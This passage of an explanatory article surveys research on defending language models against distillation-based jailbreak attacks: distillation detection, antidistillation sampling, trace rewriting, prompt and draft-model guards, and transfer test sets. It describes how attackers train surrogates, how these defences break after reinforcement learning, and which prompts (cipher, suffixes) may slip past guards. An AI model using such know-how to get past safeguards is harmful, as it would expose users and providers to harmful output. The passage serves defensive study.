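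Anthropic doesn't say how many campaigns it misses or how many legitimate customers it wrongly flags. Even with a low rate of false alarms, most of the flagged accounts can be innocent. Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts are collecting answers for distillation. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 95 of those accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. The provider can't simply ban every account it flags, and a slower investigation gives the attacker time to finish. Anthropic says it caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still active, but a surrogate needs far less data than that campaign's 13 million exchanges.

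Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, and shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies and cloud providers. Sharing these signs could help against an attacker who moves from one service to another. The identity checks burden honest users, including researchers who look for jailbreaks in order to report them.

### Giving answers that teach a copy less

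A provider can also return less information with each answer, most simply by hiding token probabilities. This would not have affected the surrogates that Angell and colleagues trained, because those surrogates learned from text alone. Hiding the probabilities also deprives customers who use them, for example to judge how confident a model is.

Another option is to change the text so that a student learns less from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this as the teacher chooses each token. They assume that the provider doesn't know which student an attacker will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. The provider picks a task it wants to protect, such as solving maths problems, and makes a second copy of the proxy with its weights nudged in the direction that makes it worse at the task. If q(x) is the probability that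 the original proxy gives to token x, q′(x) is the probability that the worsened copy gives, and ε is the size of the nudge, then each token gets a score:

Δ(x) = (log q′(x) − log q(x)) / ε.

Tokens with a high score are ones that the worsened copy favours. Training on a token moves a student's weights in the direction that makes the token more likely. If this is roughly the direction that makes the student worse at maths, then a nudge towards worse maths also makes the token more likely, and the score picks this up. The provider then chooses the next token with probability proportional to

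exp(log p(x)/τ + λΔ(x)),

where p(x) is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets how much the score counts.

Suppose the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, their scores are −0.5 and 0.5, and τ and λ are both 1. The weights become 0.6 × e^−0.5 = 0.36 and 0.4 × e^0.5 = 0.66, so the teacher samples B about 64% of the time. If both tokens are reasonable continuations, the reader loses little. The provider has to run the proxy two extra times for every token.

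Savani and colleagues tested this on maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter proxy and student models from different families. In one test, the teacher still answered 70% of problems correctly while producing answers that left the student worse than before it trained on them. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

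Accuracy doesn't measure every fault a customer would notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives examples in which antidistillation sampling inserted random tokens or repeated one character over and over. In an example from *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), the teacher switched to another language after an English question. Such faults would annoy customers and alert an attacker, who could discard the damaged answers.

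Other researchers rewrite the teacher's reasoning after it is complete. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) points to passages of self-talk, which carry little information but strongly influence a student's training because they are hard for it to predict. The rewritten reasoning kept its information, according to human judges and automatic similarity measures. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), students trained on rewritten reasoning did little better than random guessing on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

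These defences may not last if the attacker keeps training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small students on answers from teachers that used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teachers' accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. Each student then went through reinforcement learning, in which it tried many answers to maths problems and was trained towards the correct ones. At the two lower strengths, the students almost caught up with one that had learned from unaltered answers, and did better than one that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher had become nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

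Javaheri and colleagues also tested a defence that the providers of GPT, Claude and Gemini models already use, which is to show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. An open model could expand these summaries into reasoning that was about as useful for training as the full text, when reinforcement learning followed. This finding matters less for benign-only distillation, which has so far used models' ordinary answers.

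All these experiments measured whether the student became good at a task such as maths, but someone looking for jailbreaks needs a surrogate that refuses the same requests as the target, and a surrogate can do that even if it is poor at maths. In principle, a provider could adapt antidistillation sampling to this threat by replacing the maths task with a measure of how well the proxy predicts the target's response to jailbreaks. Savani and colleagues say the provider can choose what their method protects, but they tested it only on maths.

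Reinforcement learning might also be less useful for repairing such a surrogate. The surrogate can practise maths without the target because anyone can check the answers, but to practise resembling the target it needs the target's own answers, which the provider has altered. So the failure that Javaheri and colleagues found is more serious for a provider worried about losing its model's abilities than for one worried about jailbreaks. No experiment has shown either point for jailbreaks.

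### Filters outside the model

Harmful content finally appears when the attacker sends the jailbreak to the target. An external safeguard can look for it in the prompt, the answer or both.

Angell and colleagues recommend safeguards such as constitutional classifiers. They argue that a separate filter can be designed solely for safety, whereas a chat model has to be both helpful and harmless. It may also be easier to recognise a harmful answer after a model has written it than to train the model never to write one.

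Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, measured the effect of checking the target's answer as well as the prompt. They used LlamaGuard 2, an open model with 8 billion parameters that labels text as safe or unsafe. A guard that reads only the prompt can reject it before the target starts answering, but it may miss the meaning of a disguised request. With one 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the target, LlamaGuard 2 caught 71.6% of the prompts made by AutoDAN, an automated method that produces fairly natural text. A guard that also reads the answer has more information, but the target has to write the whole answer first. The table includes a third design, in which a very small model drafts possible answers for the guard to read.

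| What the guard reads | Harmless prompts accepted | Time to reject an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 98% | 0.3 to 0.4 seconds |
| Prompt and the target's answer | 98% to 99% | Up to 8.8 seconds with one target, over 334 with another |
| Prompt and a small model's draft answers | 98% | 0.4 to 1.4 seconds |

The times come from large models running on a single graphics processor, so a commercial service would probably be much faster. False alarms may be a bigger problem. If a guard accepts 98% of harmless prompts, a service that receives a million of them a day will refuse 20,000. Cai and colleagues also tested a filter that blocks prompts a language model finds improbable, which should be good at catching nonsense suffixes. It caught more attacks than the other guards in some tests, but accepted only 88% of harmless prompts.

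### Letting a small model try the prompt first

The third design in the table uses transfer for defence. If a jailbreak made for a large model also affects a small one, the provider can test a prompt on the small model first and check the answer. The user never sees the small model's answers, so it doesn't matter if they are badly written or harmful.

Cai and colleagues used draft models with 125 million and 135 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the largest targets. The draft model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and LlamaGuard 2 checks each one. If it flags more than 15% (at least four) as unsafe, the system refuses the prompt. The system also treats a refusal by the draft model as a sign that the prompt is harmful.

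The system can catch a jailbreak that works only some of the time on the draft model. If each draft had an independent 30% chance of being unsafe, at least four of the 20 would be unsafe about 89% of the time. If a harmless prompt had a 1% chance of producing an unsafe draft, this would happen about once in 24,000 prompts. If a jailbreak made only one draft in ten unsafe, the system would catch it only about 13% of the time. These figures are illustrative, because real drafts from the same model aren't fully independent.

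Compared with checking the prompt alone, the better of the two draft models reduced missed attacks by an average of 57% for adversarial suffixes, but by only 7.74% for AutoDAN prompts. The system also missed fewer attacks on average than a guard that read the target's real answer. That advantage varied widely between attacks and targets, so the average is a poor guide to any one case.

The large improvement for suffixes is surprising, because Meade and colleagues had found that suffixes often failed to transfer from one model to another. The reason may be that a suffix leaves the harmful request readable, and a tiny draft model with little or no safety training may answer it whether or not the suffix has any effect. In that case the jailbreak hasn't really transferred, but the provider still learns that the prompt leads to harmful text. This explanation also suggests that a prompt written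 in cipher would pass, because a tiny model can't decode a cipher that a large target understands and would probably produce harmless nonsense.

Cai and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the draft model and try to account for it, but they didn't test any such attacks. They think a gradient search against both models at once would be difficult because the models divide text into tokens differently. This is plausible for suffixes, but attackers can also write or select jailbreaks without gradients. Attacks made on a distilled surrogate would be another useful test. If distillation helps an attacker find weaknesses specific to the target, those attacks should be less likely to affect an unrelated draft model.

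### Testing a model with other models' jailbreaks

Providers can also use transfer to test a model before they release it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, built a set of test prompts from attacks on four small open models, which they call development models. They ran several existing attack methods on 200 harmful requests, tried the resulting prompts on all four development models, and kept the 500 that worked on the most models. "Distillation" here refers to this selection, not to training a surrogate.

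On ten other models, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average. A random 500 from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, so most of the improvement came from choosing prompts that had already worked on several models. However, the selected prompts covered only 77.5% of the original requests. Picking the best prompts for each request covered all of them but lowered the average success rate to 73.3%.

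When Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues removed both Llama models from the development set and rebuilt the test set, its success rate on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. Attackers can therefore get high success rates against some models with readable jailbreaks and a few unrelated surrogates, without collecting any answers from the target for distillation.

A provider can run the same prompts on each new version of its model to see whether the model has become safer. It shouldn't rely on one list for long, because developers can train a model to refuse the listed prompts without making it much safer against others. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues designed their procedure so that providers can add new attacks and build a new set of prompts. When the researchers rebuilt their own set without any of the original prompts, the ten models ranked in much the same order.

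To test whether harmless answers expose its model to attack, a provider would have to carry out such an attack itself. It could train a surrogate on the model's harmless answers, develop new attacks on the surrogate, and measure how many get past the model and its filters. The surrogate would show which weaknesses an outsider could find, though the provider doesn't need a surrogate to find weaknesses because it has white-box access.

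### Is better safety training a waste of effort?

Angell and colleagues conclude that safeguards in a model's weights are vulnerable to distillation in a way that "strengthening these guardrails cannot fix". In the ICLR version, they similarly call jailbreak transfer a consequence of aligned representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training". If they are right, a provider would do better to spend its money on filters.

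In their three pairs of models, measured transfer rose after distillation even though the targets had safety training. The researchers tested only one version of each target, so their results can't show what stronger safety training would have done. Even if distillation always raises transfer by half, a target on which 2% of attacks would otherwise succeed is much better off than one on which 40% would, because the rates would rise to 3% and 60%.

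Safety training should also help, because a surrogate can help an attacker find weaknesses in the target but can't create them. If training removes some, there are fewer to find. Angell and colleagues could reply that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, and that refusal training leaves those flaws in place. That may be true of ordinary refusal training, but developers can also change the representations.

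Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues tested one model that had been through training of this kind. Its developers had modified an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, a method that alters internal representations to interrupt harmful answers. The test prompts succeeded against it 7.0% of the time. The average across all ten models was 81.8%, which means the other nine averaged about 90%. The safeguards responsible for this difference were all in the model's weights.

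This is strong evidence that training can stop many jailbreaks that work on other models, but it isn't a test of the surrogate attack. The researchers chose the prompts using four development models without circuit breakers and didn't adapt them to this one. An attacker who trained a surrogate on the model's own answers might find prompts that worked better against it. Meade and colleagues' results are a little more encouraging, because their preference-trained Llama 2 model was hard to attack even with full access to its weights.

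Safety training can also make a model less useful. Among the development models, attacks succeeded least often on Llama 2, which earlier researchers had found to refuse many harmless requests. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues didn't measure such refusals, so their results don't show how much the circuit breakers reduced usefulness. A fair comparison between safety training and an external filter would measure which stops more attacks at the same rate of false refusals.

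The two kinds of safeguard are also less different than they sound, because an external classifier is usually a trained neural network too, and an attacker might find its weaknesses on a similar model. The classifier does have an advantage against this method, since harmless answers reveal little about what it would block.

A provider that controls access to its model can use both safety training and a filter. In the earlier example, 30% of attacks got past the model, but only 3% got past the filter as well. If the two still worked independently, either safety training that let only 3% of attacks past the model or a filter that missed only 1% would reduce the final figure to 0.3%. If the model's weights are public, anyone who runs it on their own computer can leave the filter out. Only the safety training comes with the model, and someone with the weights can try to remove that too.
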